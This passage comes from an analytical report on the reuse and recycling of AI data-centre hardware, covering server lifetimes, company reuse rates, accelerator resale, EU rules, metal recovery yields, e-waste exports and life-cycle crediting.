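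Their calculation assumes 800 kilograms of CO2e for making the host, 120 for making the GPU and 600 a year for electricity, with GPU efficiency doubling every 3.5 years. Replacing GPUs every three years and hosts every nine emits about 16% less over ten years than replacing everything every four years. Most of the saving comes from keeping the hosts longer. When the calculation is repeated with purchases counted in the year they occur, the saving is 15%, or 12% if only the hosts are kept longer and GPUs are still replaced every four years.

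The result depends heavily on the starting figures. In Google's own assessment, the host's share is below half, and the footprint NVIDIA reports for a B200 is more than twice the figure used here for the GPU. With NVIDIA's 284 kilograms for the GPU and the Jean Zay supercomputer's 350 kilograms of host per GPU, the same calculation gives a saving of only about 6%.

Wear is unlikely to keep the host from lasting nine years. Li and colleagues estimate that over five years, a processor used 20% of the time ages by only 0.8 years and a solid-state drive by about one year. Compatibility is a greater risk, because a host bought for one generation of accelerators would have to work with the next two, and each generation has tended to need more power, more cooling and a different baseboard.

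### Company programmes and their reuse rates

The largest operators already sort their retired equipment. Microsoft opened its first Circular Center, a site for dismantling and sorting cloud servers, in Amsterdam in 2020 and has since added others. Staff return some parts to Microsoft's own stock, sell others and send the rest to recyclers. In its 2025 environmental report, Microsoft gave a "reuse and recycling rate" of 90.9% for servers and components in 2024, just above its target.

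The rate combines reuse and recycling, which have very different benefits. A company that reuses 10% of its equipment and recycles 80% reports the same 90% as one that reuses 80% and recycles 10%. Recycling recovers some of the metals, but shredding the chips wastes the carbon emitted to make them. If a company calculates the rate by weight, steel cases and heatsinks make up most of the total, so it could shred every memory module without visibly lowering the figure. Amazon's reports have the same weakness, since they count hardware kept out of landfill whether it was resold or recycled.

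Google reported that 29% of the parts it used to build, maintain and upgrade its servers in 2023 came from refurbished stock. This share is a better measure of avoided purchases than a rate based on the equipment leaving a data center, because it shows how much of Google's need for parts was met by old equipment. However, it still counts a cable and a processor as one part each.

None of these rates covers accelerators separately. A company could report 90% for its fleet as a whole and scrap most of its GPUs.

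### Why accelerators are harder to pass on

NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators often work only in the type of machine they were designed for. The V100s in DumpsterCluster need special baseboards, which the team had to buy used. A GB200 board also needs the rack's switches, power supply and coolant pipes. A university with an air-cooled server room could install a used A100 card with a standard connector but could not easily run part of a liquid-cooled rack.

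At an industry meeting in 2026, Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argued that operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before installing it (Vincent 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Re-Teck earns money from handling retired equipment, but the point is sound, because changing a rack's cooling or connectors after it has been built is expensive.

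Other obstacles are legal or administrative:

- A second owner of V100s has to keep old versions of CUDA running or write new programs, as the DumpsterCluster team did.
- NVIDIA sells some of its data-centre software by subscription, and a second owner may have to pay for it again.
- American export rules apply to used A100s and H100s as well as new ones, which closes China to legal resale of the cards that its repair shops already handle.
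- Owners often shred drives because they fear that customers' data will leak. Software can erase a working drive, and high-bandwidth memory loses its contents without power, so this fear is a poor reason to destroy an accelerator.

Demand for older accelerators falls quickly, and their prices fall with it. The 16-gigabyte V100 cost $10,000 at launch in 2018, $215 in May 2024 and about $60 in March 2026. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Running a V100 at its rated power for a year costs about $315 at American industrial electricity prices, five times the card's price. An owner therefore has little reason to test and pack a V100 for sale.

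### The EU's rules for servers

European law addresses some of these obstacles for the host. *Towards Green AI* (2024) contrasts a voluntary pact of European data-centre operators, which includes reuse and repair, with the binding ecodesign rules of Regulation 2019/424. The regulation requires manufacturers to make parts removable, provide eight years of firmware and supply a tool for securely deleting data. They must also give repairers and recyclers disassembly instructions, and state roughly how much cobalt is in a server's batteries and how much neodymium is in its hard disks.

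The regulation exempts servers with built-in accelerators from its limits on idle power, and it does not require one generation of accelerators to fit the baseboard of another. It therefore makes a host's memory easier to reuse than an AI server's most carbon-intensive parts.

The regulation required the European Commission to review it by March 2022. In 2024 the EU replaced the underlying directive with a broader law, the Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, which allows the Commission to set rules on recycled content, ease of upgrading and digital records of a product's materials. The 2019 server rules stay in force until the Commission adopts a replacement.

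### Does a used part replace a new one?

Wang, Berger and colleagues count reused parts as having no embodied emissions, and Cao and colleagues do so in their more favourable scenario. This is reasonable if the parts would otherwise be shredded, but the saving still depends on how much new production they displace.

EcoServe estimates that making new memory causes about 0.29 kilograms of CO2e per gigabyte, so reusing 256 gigabytes of Meta's old memory avoids about 74 kilograms. The reused memory and its two chips draw about 50 watts, compared with about 44 watts for the same amount of new memory. The table shows the resulting saving per server over five years, in kilograms of CO2e.

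| Displaced share | Very clean grid (0.03 kg per kWh) | Average grid (0.4 kg per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +66 | −31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −453 |
| 0 | −66 | −876 |

The extra electricity grows as the displaced share falls, because reused memory that replaces nothing adds its full 50 watts, though the server can then do more work. The first row also depends on Meta's inconsistent power figures. Another table in the same paper gives 30 watts for the reused memory, which would turn the −31 into a saving of more than 300 kilograms.

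Reusing old memory is better for the environment when it displaces entire servers. If a quarter fewer servers do the same work, each remaining one replaces a third of another, and that third draws roughly 130 to 170 watts. The old memory draws less than that, so reuse would save electricity as well as manufacturing emissions, unless the busier servers draw much more power. Meta's live tests are the best available evidence of displacement in AI-related hardware because they show how many servers the same work needs with and without the old memory.

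These trials do not show how reuse affects the wider market. During a shortage, memory factories sell everything they can make. If Meta buys fewer new modules, another customer probably buys them instead, and the factories produce as many as before. Reuse could then displace almost no new production in the short run. Over several years it should displace more, because weaker demand gives memory makers less reason to build new factories.

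For accelerators, the displaced share is probably lower still. Matching one H100 takes about 210 V100s on the 70-billion-parameter model and about 17 on the small one, so counting each resold card as one avoided new card would greatly overstate the benefit. The buyer of a $60 card may also not have planned to spend $18,500 on a used H100, let alone buy a new B200, and might otherwise have bought another used card, rented computing or bought nothing. Cao and colleagues report that some organisations waited more than six to twelve months for new GPUs during recent shortages. Such buyers might use old cards until the new ones arrive and then run both.

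Nobody appears to have measured what share of reused servers or accelerators replace new ones. The closest evidence is for phones. Makov and Font Vivanco (2018), in *Does the Circular Economy Grow the Pie?*, estimated that about a third of the emissions saved by reusing smartphones, and possibly all of them, could be lost because people buy more phones or spend the money they save on other things. Companies may respond differently, but those with more computing work than their hardware can handle have an even stronger reason than phone buyers to add cheap used equipment without buying less new equipment.

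## Recycling: laboratory results, plant recovery and collection statistics

Equipment that nobody will buy, whole or in parts, goes to a recycler. Recycling recovers metals but destroys the processor and memory, whose production accounts for 82% of the emissions from making an A100. Recycling accelerators therefore helps mainly by reducing mining, and it lowers their carbon footprint only slightly.

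### From the data centre to the refinery

A formal recycler first removes whatever is dangerous or valuable. European law requires recyclers to remove batteries, external cables and most circuit boards larger than 10 square centimetres. In a server, that covers the main board, the small battery on it and the accelerator boards. Workers usually also remove power supplies, memory modules and large heatsinks, because these sell for more when kept separate from other scrap.

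A shredder tears the rest into pieces a few centimetres across. A magnet pulls out the steel. A spinning magnetic rotor then induces electric currents in the aluminium and copper, which throws them clear of the plastic. Steel goes to a steelworks, aluminium to a remelting plant, and copper and circuit boards to a copper smelter. Much of the plastic goes to an incinerator.

The smelter melts the boards at about 1,200°C, along with other copper scrap or ore. The plastic in the boards burns and supplies part of the heat, so the plant needs good filters to catch dioxins. Oxygen blown through the melt separates the metals according to how strongly they bind it:

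- Copper binds oxygen weakly and stays metallic.
- Gold, silver, palladium and platinum bind it even more weakly and dissolve in the molten copper.
- Silicon, aluminium, tantalum and the rare earths bind it strongly. They turn into oxides and float off in the slag, a glassy rock that smelters sell for road building.
- Gallium ends up partly in the slag and partly in the dust that the filters catch, because one of its oxides evaporates in the furnace.

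A refinery then casts the copper into plates and uses an electric current to dissolve them in an acid bath. Copper of 99.99% purity settles on the opposite plate, nickel stays in the liquid, and the precious metals sink to the bottom as sludge. Chemists separate the gold, silver, palladium and platinum from the sludge. A modern plant recovers more than 95% of the gold and palladium that enter its furnace.

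Smelters could in principle extract tantalum and gallium from slag and dust, but by then the furnace has mixed a few grams of these metals with tonnes of other oxides. The metals would also be worth little. A gram of gallium is worth 58 cents at the 2025 price of US imports, and five grams of tantalum are worth about $1.40 at the ore price of early 2026.

### Three steps that multiply

The share of a metal that recycling returns to use is a product of three shares:

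recovery = share collected × share separated × share refined

If collectors receive 85% of old equipment, sorting plants send 80% of its gold to a smelter, and the smelter and refinery extract 95% of that, the overall recovery is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 65%. About a third of the gold is lost even though each step works well.

Separation often captures much less than 80% of the metal. Chancerel, Meskers and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of Precious Metal Flows During Preprocessing of Waste Electrical and Electronic Equipment*, followed a tonne of old computer and telephone equipment through a German plant that relied on shredding. Only about a quarter of the gold and palladium, and 12% of the silver, reached a fraction from which a smelter could extract them. The rest stayed with the steel, aluminium, plastic and dust. If separation captures 25% instead of 80%, the recovery in the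 example falls to 20%. Removing the boards by hand before shredding avoids most of this loss, and server boards are large and easy to lift out.

*2050 Critical Raw Materials Outlook for Waste Electrical and Electronic Equipment* (Iattoni, Bottausci and colleagues, 2025) has the best recent figures by element. The figures come from a model of e-waste in the EU, Britain, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland in 2022, based on measured product compositions and data from recyclers. The table shows the results, with the amount of neodymium taken from slides by UNITAR, the United Nations training institute that led the work.

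| Element | In the year's e-waste, tonnes | Collected under EU rules | Share of that sent on for refining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 376,000 | 50% | 86% | 43% |
| Aluminium | 496,000 | 48% | 87% | 42% |
| Tungsten | 3,300 | 42% | 71% | 30% |
| Palladium | 9 | 56% | 40% | 22% |
| Gallium | 6 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Neodymium | 1,600 | about half | almost none | about 0% |

The last column is too high for some elements and too low for others. Iattoni and colleagues count a metal as recovered once a plant sends it on for further processing, even inside a circuit board. The gallium in the table therefore probably goes to copper smelters, which lose it. The copper figure is too low because the model treats everything outside the official system as lost. Two thirds of that equipment, or 3.3 million tonnes, goes into ordinary metal scrap, from which shredding companies extract copper.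 If two thirds of the uncollected copper took this route and half of it were recovered, overall copper recovery would rise from 43% to about 60%.

The worldwide end-of-life recycling rates that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published in 2011 are still cited. They were over 50% for copper, gold, silver and palladium, and under 1% for gallium, tantalum and the rare earths. The high rates for precious metals came mainly from jewellery, coins and car catalysts. For electronics alone, the rates were 10 to 15% for gold and 5 to 10% for palladium. Newer data show the same division between metals. Hub-4's *Global Trends in Critical Material Recovery* reports that recycling provided more than 20% of the annual supply of platinum-group metals in 2025, with much lower rates for rare earths and semiconductor materials.

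None of these rates is specific to servers. Iattoni and colleagues put servers in the same category as washing machines and dishwashers. Collection is probably much better for servers than for household goods, because a few large companies own most servers and retire them in bulk under contract. If so, separation is the weakest step for accelerators retired by their first owner. A card that passes through several resellers is more likely to go uncollected.

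### What one A100 is worth as scrap

The laboratory that dissolved an A100 measured enough of its metals to estimate its scrap value. The table multiplies the mass of each metal by its rounded market price at the start of 2026. The prices per kilogram were $12.50 for copper, $40 for tin and $16 for nickel. The prices per gram were $140 for gold, $52 for palladium, $65 for platinum and $2.30 for silver.

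| Metal | Heatsink | Board, chip and power modules | Whole card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $16.25 | $0.93 | $17.20 |
| Palladium | $2.50 | $7.90 | $10.40 |
| Gold | $4.15 | $1.80 | $5.95 |
| Platinum | $3.25 | $0.45 | $3.70 |
| Silver | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.30 |
| Tin and nickel | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Total | about $28 | about $12 | about $39 |

The heatsink's precious metal content is doubtful, and a recycler who sells the heatsink as clean copper would not be paid for those metals. Without them, the card is worth about $28 before the smelter's charges.

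A used 40-gigabyte A100 sold for about $1,900 in 2026, roughly 50 times its scrap value. Even if every metal price doubled, an owner would earn far more by selling a working card than by scrapping it. The gap is much smaller for the V100, which sells for about $60. If it contains similar amounts of metal, its scrap is worth between half and two thirds of its resale price. Owners can also sell cards for scrap without a test report, so many V100s will probably be scrapped while they still work.

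Labour costs determine how far a recycler takes a card apart. At $40 an hour, five minutes with a screwdriver costs about $3.30 and yields $16 worth of clean copper. A shredder would also capture much of that copper, but in a mixture that sells for less, so removing it by hand pays only if the difference in sale value exceeds $3.30. Spending half an hour removing the small parts from the board would cost $20, more than all the metal in the board, chip and power modules is worth. Higher prices for minor metals hardly change this. The IEA reports that tungsten prices rose sixfold through 2025 and early 2026, but the 10 grams in an ordinary server would still be worth only about $2.

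The environmental value of the copper is larger than its price suggests. A mine with ore that is 0.5% copper must crush about 275 kilograms of rock to get the 1.37 kilograms in one card. The heatsink is already almost pure copper, and removing a few screws separates it from the card.

### Magnets from data-centre disks

The largest test on data-centre scrap used hard disk magnets, which contain neodymium, praseodymium and dysprosium. These metals are normally melted down with the steel. Western Digital's *Giving HDD Rare Earth Elements New Life* describes the pilot, which the disk maker ran with Microsoft and two recycling companies. The partners finished it in December 2024 and announced it in April 2025.

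Microsoft supplied retired drives from several American data centres, but the project had to work with shredded material that also contained solid-state drives and mounting frames. PedalPoint Recycling sorted the material and sent the magnets and steel to Critical Materials Recycling, which dissolved the magnets without acid, using copper salts that selectively extract the rare earths. TechSpot reports a purity of up to 99.5%. The method came from Ames National Laboratory's own research hub, according to the laboratory's *Western Digital, Microsoft launch initiative to recycle critical minerals*.

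Western Digital reports a yield of about 90% for rare earths and other elements, and that the partners captured about 80% of all the shredded material. The 80% is measured by total weight, which is mostly aluminium and steel, so the share of magnet fragments that reached the chemical step cannot be determined from it. If that share was also 80%, the yield from shredder to oxide would be about 72%. The company also reports a carbon footprint 95% lower than that of mining.

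The pilot processed about 22 tonnes. A typical 650-gram disk contains about 15 grams of magnet, roughly 30% of it rare earths. At that rate, the project recovered around 140 kilograms of rare earths, or less if the mounting frames made up much of the weight. Mines worldwide produced 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. The pilot is good evidence that the chemistry works on real shredded drives, but it was too small to show that a plant could earn back its costs.

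Disks are also an unusually good source of rare earths. Of the 10.7 million tonnes of European e-waste in 2022, only 300,000 tonnes were components containing neodymium, and the neodymium made up about 0.5% of their weight. The magnets in fans and pumps are smaller and harder to find. Resource Recycling reported in September 2026 that only some sources of rare earths are worth recycling. Daoud's *Recycling rates for rare earths could double by 2040* (2026) describes a more hopeful outlook, but the Global E-waste Monitor (2024) puts recycling at about 1% of rare-earth demand, so doubling that share would still leave about 98% to be mined. AI servers store data mostly on flash memory, which has no magnets, so the disks come mainly from the storage systems around them.

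### Laboratory yields and industrial output

The results for other metals come from very different scales, and a high percentage from a beaker says little about a plant.

| Target | Work | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths in disks | Western Digital and partners, 2024 | pilot, about 22 tonnes | about 90% yield |
| Tantalum capacitors | ADIR, an EU project, 2019 | demonstrator, about 1,000 phones and 800 server boards | several kilograms of sorted parts |
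| Gallium in factory dust | Swain and colleagues, 2015 | laboratory, 20 grams per litre | 74% dissolved |
| Copper, nickel, zinc and aluminium, with microbes | Brandl and colleagues, 2001 | laboratory, up to 10 grams per litre | over 90% dissolved |
| Gold, with a chemical solution | the Royal Mint, Britain, from 2024 | plant for up to 4,000 tonnes of boards a year | over 99% of the gold, according to the company |

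The main difficulty in recycling tantalum is sorting out the capacitors that contain it. These capacitors are often more than a third tantalum by weight, far richer than any ore, and several laboratories have dissolved more than 90% of the tantalum from capacitors already removed from circuit boards. The ADIR project built a machine that finds the capacitors with cameras and removes them with a laser. Its output of a few kilograms came from selected boards, and a commercial plant would need a steady supply of boards with enough tantalum to pay for the machine time.

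Industrial gallium recycling relies on factory waste, and scrap from used products contributes practically nothing. Wafer makers return gallium-rich offcuts and sawdust. The power chips in newer servers often use gallium nitride, which resists acid. Swain and colleagues dissolved less than 5% of the gallium in dust from an LED factory with hot hydrochloric acid alone. They reached 74% only after milling the dust with soda and heating it, which adds energy and cost. A server chip contains far less gallium per gram than that dust.

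Bacteria and fungi can dissolve metals by producing acids or by regenerating iron compounds that attack copper. This avoids a furnace, but it takes days, and high concentrations of scrap poison the microbes. At 10 grams of scrap per litre, one tonne of crushed boards needs 100,000 litres of liquid. The process may therefore suit small regional plants, but it is poorly suited to the volumes that a copper smelter handles.

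Solvents work faster: the Royal Mint's solution dissolves gold from boards at room temperature within minutes. The Royal Mint's figure of 4,000 tonnes is the plant's capacity and doesn't show how much it processes. The British startup DEScycle was testing another alternative to smelting in April 2026, according to Resource Recycling.

Khalatbari tried some of the cheaper methods on old graphics cards. Caustic soda at 60°C removed the varnish in three hours, and an ordinary solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, loosened the resin over 48 hours until the copper layers could be separated by hand. He and a chemist could not recover the gold, even after several days of dissolving and filtering. All these methods aim mostly at metals that smelters already recover. The Global E-waste Monitor found that e-waste's share of patent applications had risen fivefold since 2010, but it found hardly any sign of growth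 in patents for recovering critical raw materials.

### How much e-waste anyone collects

The world produced 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, and the Global E-waste Monitor could document proper collection and recycling for 22.3% of it.

| Route in 2022 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Documented collection and sound recycling | 13.8 |
| Recycling outside the official system in richer countries | 16 |
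| Handling in poorer countries, mostly by informal workers | 18 |
| Household rubbish, mostly landfill | 14 |

The share of e-waste documented as recycled ranges from under 1% in Africa to 43% in Europe. Since 2010, e-waste has grown almost five times as fast as documented recycling. The metals in e-waste generated in 2022 were worth about $91 billion, of which recyclers recovered $28 billion worth. This recovery avoided the mining of 900 million tonnes of ore and the emission of 52 million tonnes of CO2e.

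The 22.3% figure is a minimum for metal recovery, because much of the 16 million tonnes outside the official system is shredded, which recovers steel and copper. The figure is the tonnage that recyclers and governments report, divided by a modelled total.

Europe has at least three e-waste collection rates. The Monitor's 43% covers the whole continent, including countries with weak collection systems. Iattoni and colleagues give 54% for the EU and four neighbours, measured against the waste those countries generated. Eurostat's *12.3 kg of e-waste per person collected in the EU* (2026) compares 12.3 kilograms collected per person in 2024 with 32.4 kilograms of new equipment sold, which gives a rate of 38%. EU countries must collect either 65% of average annual sales over the previous three years or 85% of the waste generated, and the EU as a whole falls well short of both targets.

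Comparing collection with sales understates how well collection is working. Sales per person grew by 79% between 2015 and 2024, with solar panels and large appliances among the main causes, and a solar panel sold in 2024 should not become waste for about 25 years. Servers also lower the ratio when companies buy many more each year than they retire. Collection rose over the same period from 7.3 to 12.3 kilograms per person. National results range from 4.7 kilograms in Cyprus to 18.9 in Bulgaria.

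### Exports and informal recycling

About 5.1 million tonnes of e-waste crossed national borders in 2022. By the Monitor's estimate, 3.3 million of those went from rich countries to poorer ones without controls or documents. Nobody can count such shipments directly, so campaigners have tracked individual devices.

The Basel Action Network (BAN) hid 205 GPS trackers in broken printers and screens and gave the devices to American recyclers and charities. According to its 2016 report *Scam Recycling*, about a third left the country, mostly for Asia. In a similar test of 314 devices in ten EU countries, published in 2019, only 19 were exported, 11 of them probably illegally. In 2025 BAN cited trade records in accusing ten American companies of shipping more than 10,000 containers of suspected e-waste over two years, mainly to Malaysia. Several of the companies deny it.

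The GPS tracking tests are strong evidence of where the tracked devices went, but weaker evidence for national totals, because BAN chose where to drop off the devices. The container figures cover far more equipment, but nobody opened the containers. None of the tests involved accelerators. Worn-out cards from later owners are more likely to be exported than cards retired by large companies, because a company that retires thousands of cards at once has more to lose from a scandal than a small electronics shop, and working cards are too valuable to dump.

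Not all exported equipment goes straight to the dump. Khalatbari interviewed repairers and scrap workers in Accra, Ghana, and bought graphics cards there. He and a friend got one from the late 2000s running under Windows XP. Iattoni and colleagues cite studies in which 30 to 70% of the equipment in undocumented shipments was waste, so the rest may still have been usable.

Informal workers recover copper, iron and aluminium well, often better than a shredder, because they take devices apart by hand. They do harm when they burn cables to remove the insulation or strip boards with acid. The Monitor estimates that badly managed e-waste releases 58 tonnes of mercury and 45,000 tonnes of plastic containing brominated flame retardants each year.

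Evidence of damage to health is strongest for lead. Huo and colleagues (2007) measured lead in the blood of 165 children in Guiyu, then China's best-known e-waste town, and in a neighbouring town without the industry. The average was 15.3 micrograms per decilitre in Guiyu and 9.9 in the other town. Recycling is the most likely cause of the difference, although the level in the neighbouring town was also high, probably because of other sources. In 2019 researchers from BAN and the International Pollutants Elimination Network tested eggs from hens that foraged at Agbogbloshie, Accra's main scrapyard. Eating one egg would expose an adult to 220 times the European daily limit for dioxin. This result shows severe contamination at one site but does not measure illness.

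An accelerator's heatsink poses little danger at an informal recycling site, because a worker can unscrew it and sell it as copper. The circuit board, which contains resin, solder and traces of gold, is more dangerous because people burn it or put it in acid.

### The Basel rules and the EU's 25% benchmark

The Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste, has covered all e-waste since 1 January 2025, whether hazardous or not. An exporter needs written consent from the importing country before shipping. The EU bans exports of e-waste to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States never ratified the convention, and members may trade e-waste with non-members only under a separate agreement.

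The main weakness is the line between waste and used goods. The convention does not cover working second-hand equipment, and trade codes do not distinguish used devices from new ones, so a dishonest exporter can label scrap as a shipment for reuse. Stricter rules also slow legal shipments, because exporters have to wait for consent. Many countries need to send their circuit boards abroad, since only a few smelters in the world can process them well. Resource Recycling reported in November 2026 that the restrictions were encouraging investment in domestic recycling while closing overseas markets.

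The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act, adopted in 2024, sets a benchmark that by 2030 European recycling plants should have the capacity to supply 25% of the EU's yearly consumption of strategic raw materials. The benchmark applies to these materials as a group, so copper and aluminium could meet much of it by weight while recycling of others stays near zero. In the European Commission's 2023 assessment, scrap from used products met 55% of EU demand for copper and 42% for tungsten, but only about 1% for neodymium and none for gallium. The European Court of Auditors reported in February 2026 that ten of the 26 critical materials it examined for the energy transition were not recycled.

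Iattoni and colleagues project that, if current trends continue, better treatment will raise copper recovery from European e-waste only from 43% in 2022 to 44% in 2030. With better collection and sorting, they project 57%. UNITAR estimates in *Europe's vast 'urban mine' is mapped* that recycling all kinds of waste, from e-waste to cars and buildings, could replace up to 33% of newly mined critical materials by 2050, or up to 47% with improved systems.

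For AI hardware, growth limits the share of demand that recycled metal can meet even further. If companies buy 50% more servers each year and keep them for five years, the equipment retired in any year equals 13% of that year's purchases. Perfect recycling could supply only 13% of the metal for new servers, and the 65% recovery in the earlier example would supply only 9%. IEA's *Recycling can bring multiple benefits* makes the same general point, that recycling reduces the need for new mines but does not eliminate it.

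### How a life-cycle assessment credits recycling

Analysts assessing a new accelerator must decide whether to credit it for metal that a recycler recovers years later. Falk and colleagues gave the A100 no credit, using the "cut-off" method at the point of "no benefit". The benefit then goes to the buyer of the recycled copper, whose product starts with a smaller footprint. Analysts who credit the accelerator instead must not also credit the buyer, or they count the same saving twice.

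The European Commission's own method splits the saving between the two products:

credit = (1 − A) × share recycled × (impact of new metal − impact of recycling)

A is the portion of the saving from recycling that goes to the buyer of the recycled material. The Commission sets it at 0.2 for metals, so the product that supplies the scrap gets the other 80%. The share recycled must be calculated by multiplying the collection, separation and refining rates, not from the refining yield alone.

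The next table applies the rules to the metal depletion from making one A100, in kilograms of antimony equivalent. With the older depletion factors that Falk and colleagues used, the metals in the finished card account for about 0.0052 kg of the 0.0064 kg total. The calculation assumes that recycling uses up no metal.

| Rule | Metal depletion |
|---|---|
| No benefit, as in the published study | 0.0064 |
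| European formula, 65% recycled | 0.0037 |
| Full credit, 65% recycled | 0.0030 |
| Full credit, 20% recycled | 0.0054 |

The choice of rule can halve the result, but most of the difference disappears when the recycling chain is poor. Gold accounts for more than 40% of the possible credit, and most of that comes from the doubtful measurement of gold in the heatsink. The carbon footprint barely changes, because the heatsink causes only 4% of the emissions from making the card.

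The published assessment leaves out informal disposal, which would raise the card's impact if included. Falk and colleagues also applied the same disposal data to cards in France and in Iowa, although the two places recycle differently. Even when only legal treatment is counted, disposal causes 18% of the card's land use and a large share of its freshwater toxicity.

The missing recycling credit and the missing informal sites do not cancel out. Recycling credits reduce the impacts of mining and refining, such as metal depletion and the toxicity of copper production. Informal recycling adds lead, dioxins and acid in places where people live and work. Including those sites would require knowing how many accelerators end up there, which nobody has counted.
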